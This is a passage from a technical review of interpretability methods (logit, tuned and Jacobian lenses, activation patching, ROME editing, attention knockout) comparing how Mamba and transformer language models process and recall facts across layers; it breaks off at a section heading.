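The residual rule shows how this relates to the logit lens. Consider a single position. A small change δ in the stream becomes δ + F′δ after the next layer, where F′ is the matrix of that layer's derivatives. Over all the remaining layers of a stack of L, the changes multiply:

J = (I + F′(L−1)) × … × (I + F′(l))

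I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. If every F′ were zero, J would equal I and the Jacobian lens would be the logit lens. Only a few factors remain near the top of the stack, so the two lenses should give similar readings there. Gurnee and colleagues found that they agree closely in the last several layers and diverge in lower layers.

The Jacobian lens assumes that an average over many contexts describes what later layers do with a vector in any particular context. The average includes later positions, so a word can appear in a reading when the model is likely to use it some tokens later. The lens is therefore better suited to finding intermediate ideas than to measuring next-token predictions. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a transformer from Anthropic, to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. At a token in the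 middle of that sentence, the readings changed from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" in successively later layers. In the last few layers, they switched to the next fragment of the sentence.

According to Gurnee and colleagues, a tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the model's output on prompts like this, because it is trained only to predict that output. The Jacobian lens has other limits. Its readings were mostly noise in the first third of the model. Ostrow, Qian and Liu (2026) also derive a bias in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. The lens favours directions in which a small change persists or grows coherently as it passes through the model, so it could miss a concept stored in another way.

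### Tuned lenses on Mamba and RWKV

Paulo and colleagues ran the main test on attention-free models, arguing that lenses need only the residual blocks that these models share with transformers. They trained tuned lenses for Mamba models with 790 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters and for a 3-billion-parameter RWKV-4. All four models, and the Pythia transformers used for comparison, were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. The lenses were trained on held-out text from the Pile.

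Perplexity fell monotonically with depth in Mamba and RWKV, as it does in transformers. The tuned lens also had clearly lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer. The published version, *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2025), plots Pythia-1.4B, Mamba-1.4B and RWKV-1.5B together by relative depth.

This is good evidence that predictions can improve with depth without attention. It is weaker evidence that the improvement is gradual, since a perplexity that went from 1,000 to 990 to 980 to 10 would also fall monotonically. Paulo and colleagues show the whole curves but don't measure how evenly the improvement is spread over the blocks.

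At the same relative depth, however, Mamba's tuned lens had a higher perplexity than the others at every model size. Mamba-2.8B still scores slightly higher than Pythia-2.8B on standard tests. If it is behind partway up but not at the end, more of its improvement must come in the later layers. The mixer explanation predicts differences of this kind, so it matters whether the recurrence causes the lag. Paulo and colleagues suspect that the embeddings cause it instead.

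### Why Mamba's early layers look worse

Mamba uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the input and to turn vectors into scores at the output (tied embeddings). The Pythia and RWKV models in the comparison use two separate matrices.

A two-token vocabulary shows what this does to the logit lens. Suppose the vector for "New" is (3, 0), the vector for "York" is (0, 3), and there is no normalisation. The model has just read "New", and the next token is "York". Before any block has run, the stream is (3, 0). With tied embeddings, each token's score is the dot product of its vector with the stream, which is 9 for "New" and 0 for "York". After the softmax, "York" has a probability of about 0.0001. The loss is therefore about 13 bits, compared with 1 bit if both tokens had equal probability.

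If the model instead has a separate unembedding in which "York" has the vector (3, 0) and "New" has (0, 3), the same stream yields 9 for "York" and 0 for "New". The lens then appears to work very well, although no block has done anything in either case.

A model with tied input and output embeddings starts by confidently predicting the token it has just read, which is nearly always wrong. Paulo and colleagues saw this in practice, with logit-lens perplexity much higher in Mamba than in RWKV in early layers and similar in later ones. The embeddings alone can produce the early gap before the text reaches the first block, so the gap is not evidence that Mamba's blocks process text differently.

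It is less clear how much tied embeddings affect the tuned lens. In the two-token example, a matrix A that swaps the two coordinates turns (3, 0) into (0, 3) and fully repairs the prediction. A trained lens should also be able to undo much of the damage in a real model, though it may not undo all of it, since one matrix has to work for some 50,000 tokens. In an example from the smallest Mamba model, with 130 million parameters, even the tuned lens returned the input tokens in the early layers. Paulo and colleagues suggest that tied embeddings explain Mamba's higher tuned-lens curve, but they did not test this. Training the same Mamba with separate embedding and unembedding matrices would test it.

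RWKV is the cleaner comparison in the meantime. It has no attention and no tied embeddings, and its tuned-lens perplexity falls with depth too.

### Can a trained lens make a model look smooth?

The swap that repaired the prediction also points to a weakness of the tuned lens. The lens can predict "York" after "New" before any block has run, because its matrix A has learned which token tends to follow which. It can therefore show a prediction that the model has not yet computed.

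A model could gather evidence for its answer steadily over 63 blocks but keep that evidence in swapped coordinates until block 64 swaps them back. The logit lens would give useless predictions for the first 63 blocks and then suddenly a correct one. The tuned lens, which measures how well the stream at a given depth predicts the model's final output after a linear translation, would show smooth improvement across the blocks. The Jacobian lens would also reveal the evidence early, because the derivatives of block 64 contain the swap. Whether this model counts as gradual depends on whether "readable" means readable by the model's own output step or by the best available linear map. Tuned-lens predictions can improve steadily even if the model forms its actual prediction all at once.

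The lens can also produce predictions that don't come from the stream. If the stream held no readable information, training could set A to zero and use b to reproduce the overall frequencies of tokens. The lens would then give the same list of common words for any text.

This possibility matters for *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025), which applied tuned lenses to four transformers and concluded that early layers predict frequent words and later layers refine those predictions. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up over 75% of the top predictions at the first layer, but only about a third at the final layer. Later layers changed almost 80% of those common-word predictions. With the logit lens, however, rare tokens made up most of the predictions at the same early layers.

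Gupta and colleagues checked whether the lens had created this pattern. They compared the average probability it gave each token with the average in the model's final output, and the two matched. But a lens that fell back on token frequencies would also pass this test. They then retrained the lens with the weight of "the" in the training objective cut a thousandfold, and "the" was still one of the two most frequent top predictions in the early layers. The objective's emphasis on common tokens is therefore unlikely to explain the result. Neither test shows whether the model itself is predicting common words or the lens defaults to them because it can't read anything from those layers.

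Another of their checks, which did not use a lens, copied the stream from a question about the sentiment of a text into the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. Pythia-6.9B still answered with one of the letters A to D after a copy into an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a copy into a later one. The change came at about the depth where the tuned lens first showed only the permitted answers at the top of its list. This match held in three of the four models and failed in Llama 3 8B. In these transformers, the lens seems to show roughly when the answer takes shape, at least for questions with a few fixed options.

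Results from the four models also cast some doubt on the embedding hypothesis. One of them, GPT-2 XL, has tied embeddings like Mamba, yet common words dominated its early tuned-lens readings too. That would not happen if the lens were mostly returning the input. Tied embeddings therefore do not always produce the pattern seen in the small Mamba model, and they may not account for all of Mamba's lag.

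Training lenses on a network with random weights would be a useful control for the smoothness of the tuned-lens curves. Any improvement with depth in that network would come from the lens and the mixing of tokens, and one could subtract it from the improvement in a trained model. Without this control, the safest conclusion from the curves is that information about the final prediction accumulates over the layers in both kinds of model. The curves are weaker evidence of when the model's prediction becomes fixed.

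### A logit lens on Mamba-2

The logit lens has no trained parts that could add smoothness to its results. In *Density Field State Space Models*, Shinde (2026) applied it to a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters and 48 blocks. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the rank of "Paris" worsened over roughly the first twelve blocks, improved rapidly between blocks 15 and 31, and stayed between second and fifth from block 35 on. Other factual prompts showed the same pattern.

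The poor start is expected with tied embeddings, which this model also has, and the early stream already contained information. At block 3, a simple classifier could identify the prompt's question type from the stream with 94% accuracy, though it relied heavily on the prompt's wording, since questions of one type often shared a template. The logit lens at the same block produced fragments such as "dust" and "undle". By block 33 it produced sensible words, including "located", "author" and "symbol".

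The rise through the middle blocks fits gradual integration, but it covers only about a third of the stack. Shinde's model is a compressed copy of the original Mamba-2, with most weights reduced to a single bit. Its perplexity is 49.2, compared with 14.3 for the original, and it rarely ranked the correct answer first. The original model may not show the same three phases.

### A lens for the recurrent state

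All the readings so far come from the residual stream. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, extended the Jacobian lens to the recurrent state. If s is the state of a block after it has processed the current token, the matrix is the average derivative of the final streams with respect to s:

J_state(l) = average of ∂(sum of final streams) / ∂s_l(t)

The sum runs over the current position and the later ones. In Mamba-2.8B, the state of one block holds 81,920 numbers, so J_state has 2,560 rows and 81,920 columns. Multiplying it by s gives a vector as wide as the residual stream, which the usual unembedding converts into words. Because the outputs of the residual and state lenses have the same format, Wang and Reid could also add them to get a joint reading. They fitted the lenses for the original Mamba, Mamba-2 and two versions of Mamba-3 on a thousand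 Wikipedia passages.

The comparison of the lenses used prompts that require an intermediate idea which is not itself the answer. The prompts covered six kinds of task: two-step reasoning questions (multihop), mappings between languages, arithmetic with several operations, poetry, word association, and typo correction. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the best rank each idea reached in any block. An idea that ranks first in some block contributes 1, one whose best rank is tenth contributes about 0.5, and one that never reaches the top hundred contributes 0. The score measures whether the ideas are readable, regardless of whether the model answers correctly.

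These are the scores for Mamba-2, over 63 of its 64 blocks:

| Task family | Logit lens, stream | Tuned lens, stream | Jacobian lens, stream | Jacobian lens, state | Joint reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | 0.379 | 0.441 | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Multilingual | 0.449 | 0.446 | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 |
| Order of operations | 0.647 | 0.666 | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Poetry | 0.049 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |
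| Association | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Typo correction | 0.292 | 0.279 | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |

The state lens beats every stream lens on all six families. Adding the state and stream readings together improves scores further on five families, most of all on multihop questions, so partly different ideas can be read from the stream and the state. When Wang and Reid shuffled the numbers in the state before applying the lens, the multihop score fell from 0.557 to 0.021, so chance does not explain that score. On poetry, the shuffled state still scored 0.049, so the unshuffled score of 0.101 is not impressive.

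Comparing the state with the Jacobian lens on the stream makes the state look somewhat better than it should, because that lens did worse than the simple logit lens on three of the six families. In Pythia-2.8B, the Jacobian lens did better than both the logit lens and the tuned lens on all six. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, notes that this lens's failures can be informative about an architecture, since its matrix comes from the model and not from fitting the output.

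The result may be weak because the average hides too much variation. Wang and Reid computed exact derivatives for Mamba-2's stream at 200 places in ordinary text and measured how similar they were, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The average similarity was 0.03 at the bottom of the stack, 0.16 at block 32 and 0.54 at block 56, so no single matrix describes well what the later blocks do with the stream in the lower half. Wang and Reid did not measure this for Pythia, so the variation may be unrelated to recurrence. The state still scores higher than the best of the three stream lenses on each task, for example 0.795 to 0.666 on arithmetic.

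The other Mamba models gave similar but less uniform results. The state scored higher than the stream on five families in the original Mamba, five in one version of Mamba-3 and four in the other. These counts give the state a small advantage because they use the better of two state lenses for each family. The joint reading scored higher than the stream on all six families in the original Mamba and on five in each version of Mamba-3.

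In Mamba, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3, ideas in the multihop, multilingual and arithmetic tasks were most readable at a lower block in the state than in the stream. For typos, the lower block was often in the stream. Whatever the state contains must have come from the stream at the current token or an earlier one, so these results don't show that the state computes an idea before the stream contains it. The stream may have carried the idea in a form the lens could not read, or carried it several words earlier. Either way, lens curves for the stream alone can make information seem to arrive later than it does.

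### "Seattle" and "May"

Wang and Reid traced one idea through a prompt about the US state that contains the Space Needle. The prompt stops just before the name of the state's northern neighbour, and Mamba-2 correctly continues with "Canada". The prompt never mentions Seattle, where the Space Needle stands, but both lenses show Seattle at the end of "Needle".

After that, the two readings diverge. In the state of block 28, "Seattle" ranks first from the end of "Needle" to the last token of the prompt. In the stream, it drops out of the top hundred at every block while the model processes "its northern border", then returns to first place at the final token, in a block above 28. The state reading suggests that the model kept the city in memory and brought it back into the stream when it was needed for the answer. This is a simpler account than the one the stream lens alone would suggest, that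 the model lost the city and worked it out again.

A question about the emerald, the birthstone for May, gave the opposite result. Mamba-2 correctly answered with the month's number, 5. "May" became prominent in the stream near the end of the prompt but never entered the top hundred in the state. So not every intermediate idea passes through the state, though the lens may have missed "May" there because it is biased toward certain directions.

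Wang and Reid chose both examples by hand, but they also ran a more systematic test with lists of 80 words. As the model read each list, they counted how many of the earlier words appeared among the five top readings of at least one block. Over the last quarter of the list, the average was 7.5 words for the state of the original Mamba and 6.7 for Mamba-2. Wang and Reid had found 0.3 words when they examined only some of the original Mamba's blocks, so these numbers reflect how much the lens can read more than how much the state stores.

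A model also doesn't necessarily use the information that can be read from its state. Editing Mamba-2's state along the lens's directions put a chosen word among the five most likely outputs in 258 of 335 trials, but the model correctly answered a question about the new word in only 2 of 90.

The lenses can detect only words that form a single token, which excludes many names. The models also differ in size, training and ability, so Wang and Reid do not attribute differences between them to architecture.

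### The transformer's memory also lies outside the stream

In the word-list test, Pythia-2.8B scored 2.1 and Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger transformer, scored 0.7. Wang and Reid read only the stream for the transformers, so comparing these scores with Mamba's does not show that Mamba remembers more of the list.

A transformer also stores information outside the residual stream, in its keys and values. When Pythia processes "its northern border", the keys and values from "Needle" are still available in all 32 layers. A lens applied to the stream at "border" does not capture them, just as it does not capture Mamba's state.

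Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B store comparable amounts of data. Pythia stores 163,840 numbers per token (2 × 2,560 in each of 32 layers). Mamba's recurrent states hold about 5.2 million numbers (81,920 in each of 64 layers), however long the text. Pythia's store reaches that size after 32 tokens and keeps growing, so it is well over twice as large by the end of an 80-word list.

Comparing only the models' streams changes the word-list result. Wang and Reid give ranges for the number of words readable in either the stream or the state, and the width of each range is the count for the stream alone. That count is 0.8 words for the original Mamba, 0.5 for Mamba-2 and 2.1 for Pythia. On this measure Pythia's stream holds more of the list than Mamba's, but Qwen's count is 0.7, so the transformers differ from each other as much as they differ from Mamba.

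A fair comparison would also require reading the stored keys and values. For values, one could compute the derivative of the final streams with respect to each stored value, much as Wang and Reid did for the state. Keys are harder to read because they act through the softmax and only determine how much weight each value gets. Since the stored keys and values come from the streams at earlier positions, one could instead apply an ordinary lens to all of those streams and keep the best rank, which would take less computation. The same procedure would be fairer to Mamba's own stream, since the state at one token summarises everything up to that point, while the stream at that token is a snapshot. In the Space Needle prompt, it would find "Seattle" in the stream as well, at the end of "Needle".

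The problem arises within a single model in Nemotron 3.5, an NVIDIA hybrid that combines Mamba-2 and attention layers. Adding the state reading to the stream reading improved its score on only four of the six families. Wang and Reid point out that this joint reading leaves out the keys and values of the attention layers. If those layers do most of the looking up, as the mixer explanation suggests, some of the missing ideas may be in their keys and values.

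## Where facts are recalled in Mamba and in transformers

A lens can show that "Seattle" is readable from a vector, but not whether the model uses it. To find out, researchers change the vector and see how the answer changes. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, did this with transformers and found that changing the middle-layer stream at the last token of a subject's name strongly affects the answer. Sharma and colleagues ran similar experiments on Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B. Both models seem to recall facts at the end of the name, in the lower and middle layers. They differ in which components are responsible and in how abruptly the information reaches the end of the prompt.

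### Copying a vector from one run into another

The method is activation patching. Sharma and colleagues illustrate it with the prompt "Michael Jordan professionally played", which the model should continue with "basketball". The experiment takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the Jordan prompt, and the experimenter saves its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, the prompt names Pelé instead, and the model answers "soccer".
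3. In the patched run, the model processes the Pelé prompt again, but at one layer and one token position the experimenter overwrites the stream with the vector saved from the Jordan run. The rest of the computation continues as usual.

The indirect effect (IE) is the share of the lost probability that the copied vector restores:

IE = (p_patched − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

Each p is the probability of "basketball". If p is 0.80 in the clean run, 0.02 in the corrupted run and 0.41 in the patched run, then IE = 0.39 / 0.78 = 0.5, so patching this one vector recovers half of the probability lost by changing the name.

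After the last layer, only the stream at the end of the prompt determines the next word, so patching it gives an IE of 1. Before the first layer, the stream at "played" is identical in both runs, so patching it gives an IE of 0. The effect at the end of the prompt must therefore rise from 0 to 1 somewhere in the stack, in any architecture. The experiment shows at what depth it rises, how abruptly, and which earlier positions matter before then.

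A high IE at the end of the name could mean that the model recalls the fact there, or only that the copied vector contains Jordan's identity, which other layers later turn into "basketball". The same shift, from the subject in early layers to the final token in late ones, also appears when there is no stored fact to recall. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports it for OLMo-2-13B, a transformer, on sentences whose missing last word is a noun from earlier in the prompt. Distinguishing recall from the movement of information requires a further test that blocks some of the computation after the patch.

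### What Meng and colleagues found in transformers

Meng and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL, a transformer with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 facts. They added random noise to the subject's embeddings, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half. They call this location the early site. Restoring the stream also had a strong effect at the late site, which is at the end of the prompt in the last layers, but an effect there is unsurprising.

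At the early site, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored the stream at the end of the name while holding the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring higher layers worked nearly as well as before. Apparently, the vector in a low layer still needs processing by the MLPs above it, while the vector in a higher layer already contains the result. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead produced no similar change. They concluded that the middle MLPs look up properties of the subject, that their outputs add up in the stream, and that attention in higher layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt.

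This adding up is a form of gradual integration. Sharma and colleagues saw hardly any pattern when they patched the output of a single MLP or attention layer in Pythia, as one would expect if many layers each contribute a little. They therefore patched ten neighbouring layers at a time.

Later work has made the role of the MLPs less certain. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, examined 17 transformers. In GPT and LLaMA models, the early MLPs had the largest effects at the end of the name. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers had large effects, although holding those layers at their corrupted values barely reduced the effect. If transformers differ in which components matter, a similar difference between Mamba and Pythia may not come from Mamba's recurrence.

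### Editing a fact does not show where it was stored

Meng and colleagues also tried to rewrite facts in the weights, using a method they named Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the second matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the vector that enters W at the last token of the name, averaged over several short texts. The value v is the output that would make the model give the new answer, which ROME finds by gradient descent. ROME then changes W so that it maps k to v. In a simplified version that treats all directions alike, the change is

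ΔW = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The edit has rank one because every row of ΔW is a multiple of k. Suppose W doubles the first of two numbers and leaves the second alone, so the key (1, 0) gives (2, 0), and we edit W to make that key give (0, 3) instead. The perpendicular key (0, 1) still gives (0, 1). But the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with the edited one, now gives (0, 2.6) instead of (1.2, 0.8), so a similar subject may lose its own facts. ROME limits this damage by accounting for which keys are common in ordinary text.

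In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that patching results barely helped predict where edits would succeed, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a transformer with 6 billion parameters. For edits at layer 6, ROME's default for that model, the patching effect had a slightly negative correlation (−0.13) with the edit's success. Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the patching results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last.

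Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what many other layers have added to the residual stream. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) propose in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* that an edit succeeds at any layer needed to recall the fact, whether or not the model stores the fact there. On either account, patching can still correctly show where the information travels, but a successful edit is poor evidence, in Mamba as well as in transformers, that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

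### Mamba-2.8B against Pythia-2.8B

Sharma and colleagues sampled 400 facts from six relations, including the cities of landmarks, the occupations of people and the headquarters of companies. They paired each subject with another subject from the same relation but with a different answer. Swapping names keeps the input natural, whereas adding noise to the embeddings may put the model in a state that no real text produces.

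Mamba has the same two sites. Patching the stream at the end of the name has a strong effect up to about block 46 of 64 and a negligible effect after that. At the end of the prompt, the effect jumps to 1.0 after block 46. So the information that distinguishes Jordan from Pelé moves from the name to the end of the prompt about 72% of the way through the blocks.

The components divide the work differently. Mamba's update, o, is a projection of the product s × g. Patching the three separately, ten blocks at a time, gave the Mamba rows below. The transformer rows combine the results for Pythia and for GPT models:

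| Component | End of the name, early and middle layers | End of the prompt, late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer MLP output | Strong | Weak |
| Transformer attention output | Weak | Strong |
| Mamba: convolution and recurrence (s) | Weak | Strong |
| Mamba: gate (g) | Weak | Weaker still |
| Mamba: whole update (o) | Strong | Strong |

The recurrence behaves like attention here, but no part of the Mamba block matches a transformer's MLP in acting strongly only at the early site. This is not very surprising, because Mamba has no separate MLP that could specialise. The table's resolution also differs between the models, since ten layers make up 31% of Pythia's stack but only 16% of Mamba's.

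Sharma and colleagues also found a sharper division between earlier and later layers in Mamba than in Pythia, though they judged this from plotted curves and did not measure sharpness. Mamba has twice as many blocks as Pythia has layers, but this would not sharpen the division, because a transfer that took up the same fraction of each stack would spread over twice as many blocks in Mamba. One possible reason is that each transformer layer has one component suited to recall and another suited to transport, so both can happen at the same depth. Mamba's blocks are all alike, so if they specialise at all, they must do so by depth. Researchers could test this idea on Mamba-3, which alternates recurrent blocks with MLPs. If the idea is right, the MLPs should act mainly at the early site, and the division by depth should be less sharp.

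### Blocking one path through the block

Sharma and colleagues adapted the blocking test to check whether recall depends on what Mamba's blocks compute at the name. They restored the Jordan vector in the Pelé run at some block, as before, but kept s, the output of the convolution and recurrence, at its Pelé values at that token position in every block. The restored vector could still pass up the stream and through the gates, but it could no longer change s at that position. They repeated this for g and for o. Blocking o removes every later update at that position, so it also blocks s and g.

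At the end of the name, each kind of blocking greatly reduced the effect of vectors restored before about block 27. Blocking o reduced it most, followed by g and then s. Blocking mattered much less for vectors restored in later blocks. As in GPT-2 XL, vectors from the lower blocks need further processing at the name, while vectors from the middle blocks already contain what later tokens need. The effect of restoring vectors moves to the end of the prompt only after block 46, so the recalled information seems to be ready nearly twenty blocks before the model's answer depends on it at the final token. At the end of the prompt, blocking o or s had a large effect in blocks 47 to 50.

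The test cannot show which part of the block stores the fact, because s and g multiply each other. Suppose that in one channel s and g are both 1 in the Pelé run, and 2 and 3 in the Jordan run. Restoring both factors raises their product from 1 to 6, a gain of 5. Keeping s at 1 cuts the gain to 2, and keeping g at 1 cuts it to 1. Blocking either factor removes most of the gain, so the damage from blocking s does not show that the recurrence recalls facts.

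The same problem affects an argument that the output projection is important. Sharma and colleagues subtracted the separate effects of s and g from the effect of o, found a remainder at the early site, and took it as confirmation of the projection's role there. In the example, restoring s alone raises the product by 1 and restoring g alone raises it by 2, which leaves a remainder of 2 from the total increase of 5. That remainder comes from the multiplication, before the projection is applied.

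### Is the jump at block 46 compatible with gradual integration?

The jump after block 46 is hard to reconcile with a strictly gradual account, in which every block would bring the final token a little closer to "basketball". But the jump reflects information moving from one token to another, and information could still build up gradually at the name. The blocking test is consistent with many of the first 27 blocks contributing to that build-up.

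Patching can also make a transfer look more abrupt than it is. If a patch puts some information about Jordan at the end of the prompt below block 46, the later blocks still bring in information about Pelé and may override it. Measuring probabilities adds to the effect. With only two candidate answers, the probability of "basketball" is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is its lead in score over "soccer". If d rises steadily from −4 to 4, the middle half of the rise, from −2 to 2, takes the probability from 0.12 to 0.88, about 79% of the whole change. A steady shift in the scores therefore looks like a jump in the IE. The Pythia curves are distorted in the same way, so these distortions alone would not make Mamba's transfer look sharper than Pythia's.

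Some Mamba layers also have specialized roles in tasks other than factual recall. *Towards Universality* (2024) tested a small Mamba model on continuing a repeated pattern and found that patching the recurrent state had the largest effect at layer 17, a smaller effect at layer 20 and almost none at other layers. The smooth lens curves for Mamba are consistent with such results because they average over all the tokens in ordinary text, most of which do not depend on a fact about an earlier name.

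### Editing and decoding facts in Mamba

Sharma and colleagues applied ROME to Mamba on the first 2,000 examples of CounterFact, a dataset of false facts for testing edits. One edit makes the model complete "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" with "England". They score an edit on efficacy (the model ranks the new answer above the old one), generalisation (it still does so when the prompt is reworded) and specificity (answers about similar subjects stay the same). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which a single low score pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. Scores of 100%, 90% and 50% give 73% rather than 80%.

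They tried each of the Mamba block's three large matrices:

| Matrix | What it feeds | Where editing works |
|---|---|---|
| W_a | Convolution and recurrence | High scores in a range of early to middle blocks, but poor generalisation in the earliest |
| W_g | Gate | Good generalisation even in early blocks, unpredictable after block 30, lower scores after about block 43 |
| W_o | The update to the stream | Best overall, with lower scores after about block 43 |

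Edits work well over a wide range of blocks, as Hase and colleagues also found in GPT-J, so success at a given block does not show that the facts are there. The decline after block 43 is more informative. An edit changes what the block adds at the end of the name, so it comes too late if later tokens have already received the information from that position. This fits the patching results, which show the transfer happening at about the same depth.

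A different experiment examined how complicated it is to get from the name to the answer. Let s now stand for the stream at the last token of the name in some middle layer, and F(s, r) for everything the model then does to find the answer for relation r, such as the sport a person played. Sharma and colleagues approximated F by a linear function,

F(s, r) ≈ βJs + b

where J is a matrix of derivatives averaged over five examples of the relation, b a constant vector and β a scaling factor. They then counted how often the linear function gave the correct answer. It succeeded on more than half of the facts for 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and for 11 of 26 in Pythia.

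For those relations, both models apparently finish most of the complicated processing by their middle layers. The approximation did badly in both models when a relation had many possible answers. This is partly due to chance, because guessing succeeds more often when there are few answers and the 50% threshold doesn't adjust for that. The similar counts are modest evidence that the two models represent facts in similar ways.

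### Does the location depend on reading from left to right?

Sharma and colleagues proposed the task explanation after seeing these similarities, so the similarities are not an independent test of it. Models that read in both directions provide a better test.

A masked diffusion model learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, and each position can draw on the words before and after it. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) compared two such models with transformers that generate text from left to right, pairing LLaDA-8B with LLaMA-3-8B and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B. Using patching, they found the same early site in all four models, at the last token of the name in the early to middle layers. The MLPs accounted for most of its effect.

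The site was weaker and more diffuse in the diffusion models, even when Park and Jo compared only facts that both models of a pair predicted with similar confidence. Edits in the diffusion models also worked best at the last token of the name, still worked at the first, and were much less effective after the name. Dream may have inherited its early site from Qwen, since its training began from Qwen's weights. LLaDA is the better test because its developers trained it from scratch.

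Recall at the end of the name therefore does not require left-to-right prediction, though such prediction may concentrate recall there. Mamba and LLaDA are both consistent with a broader form of the task explanation, in which any model that predicts text about named things benefits from looking up their properties at the name.

All these models also have residual connections, but the residual explanation does not predict at which token they recall facts. The mixer explanation does worse, because replacing attention with a recurrence left recall at the same word and in the same broad range of layers. The sharper transfer in Mamba may still be an effect of the mixer, but comparing one Mamba model with one Pythia model cannot separate that effect from those of the other differences between their blocks.

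### Hybrid models and facts in the prompt

Patching also works on Mamba for tasks other than factual recall. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, used it on a 370-million-parameter model that had to pick the right name to complete a sentence. There is little evidence about stored facts in other recurrent designs. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, cite two studies that locate factual recall in recurrent models, both on Mamba. One is by Sharma and colleagues. The other, *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* by Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), examines how the information moves between tokens.

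Zeng and colleagues studied how hybrids recall facts supplied in the prompt, which contained a small dictionary with entries such as "mango=wood" and asked for the value of one key. They cut Qwen3.5-9B off after each of its 32 layers and applied the output step directly, as a logit lens does. Accuracy stayed at chance until they included layer 19, an attention layer, which alone closed two-thirds of the gap between chance and the full model's accuracy. Scores on six general tests, which draw on knowledge stored in the weights, improved steadily. With 24 layers, the model had 94% of its final advantage over chance on the dictionary task but only 47% on the general tests. The general tests also involve reasoning and choosing among options, so they do not measure recall alone.

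The recurrent layers also contribute to the dictionary lookup, by determining which entry attention retrieves. Zeng and colleagues replaced the output of the three recurrent layers just below layer 19, at the final token, with the output from a prompt that asked about a different key. The model then gave the other key's value in 99% of cases.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, tested the two kinds of memory in Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B separately. After a model had read a text, they erased either attention's keys and values or the recurrent state. The models retained 64–98% of their normal accuracy at retrieving particular items with only the keys and values, but accuracy fell to zero with only the recurrent state. Because erasing one memory puts the model in an unnatural condition, they also combined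 the keys and values from one text with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer's content came from the text that supplied the keys and values, and its language came from the text that supplied the state.

A pure Mamba model can retrieve information only through convolution and recurrence. Hybrids also have attention, so they may move facts differently. Neither hybrid study used patching to trace facts stored in the weights. Running the Jordan and Pelé experiment on Qwen3.5 would show whether "basketball" also reaches the end of the prompt at an attention layer.

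## When information moves from the subject to the final token

Patching shows that a vector contains information the answer depends on, but not which connections brought it there. In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the final token could get information about the company directly from "Music", or indirectly through "is" and "owned". To tell these routes apart, researchers block connections between chosen tokens and measure how far the probability of the correct answer, "Apple", falls. Transformers and Mamba models move information about the subject to the final token at similar depths. They differ more in how the final token uses the rest of the prompt.

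### Attention knockout in transformers

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced the method, called attention knockout, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. In every head of a layer, it sets the attention scores between the chosen tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, so the corresponding weights become zero. Blocking one layer is often not enough, because the information may already have moved between the tokens in a lower layer. They therefore blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL, which has 48, and five at a time in GPT-J, which has 28. They tested each model on about 1,200 facts that it answered correctly.

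Blocking the final token's access to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking its access in lower layers to the other words, which express the relation, cut that probability by 35–45%. So information about the relation reaches the final token before information about the subject does. Subject information arrived in the same range of layers whether the subject came at the start of the prompt or later.

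By that depth, the stream at the end of the name contains many facts about the subject. When Geva and colleagues decoded it with the logit lens, nearly half of the top 50 words were related to the subject. They also decoded the updates that attention adds at the final token. For 68% of the facts, the correct answer was the top word in at least one of these updates, although its average rank in the stream at the name was only about 1,000th. Attention therefore picks out the property that the relation words specify, rather than just copying the most prominent word.

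*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, explains a limitation of knockout. When knockout blocks the connection between two tokens, the tokens between them can still read the earlier one and pass its information on. Knockout measures what the direct connection adds to these relays, so a small drop does not show that the information is unimportant.

### Blocking one connection in Mamba

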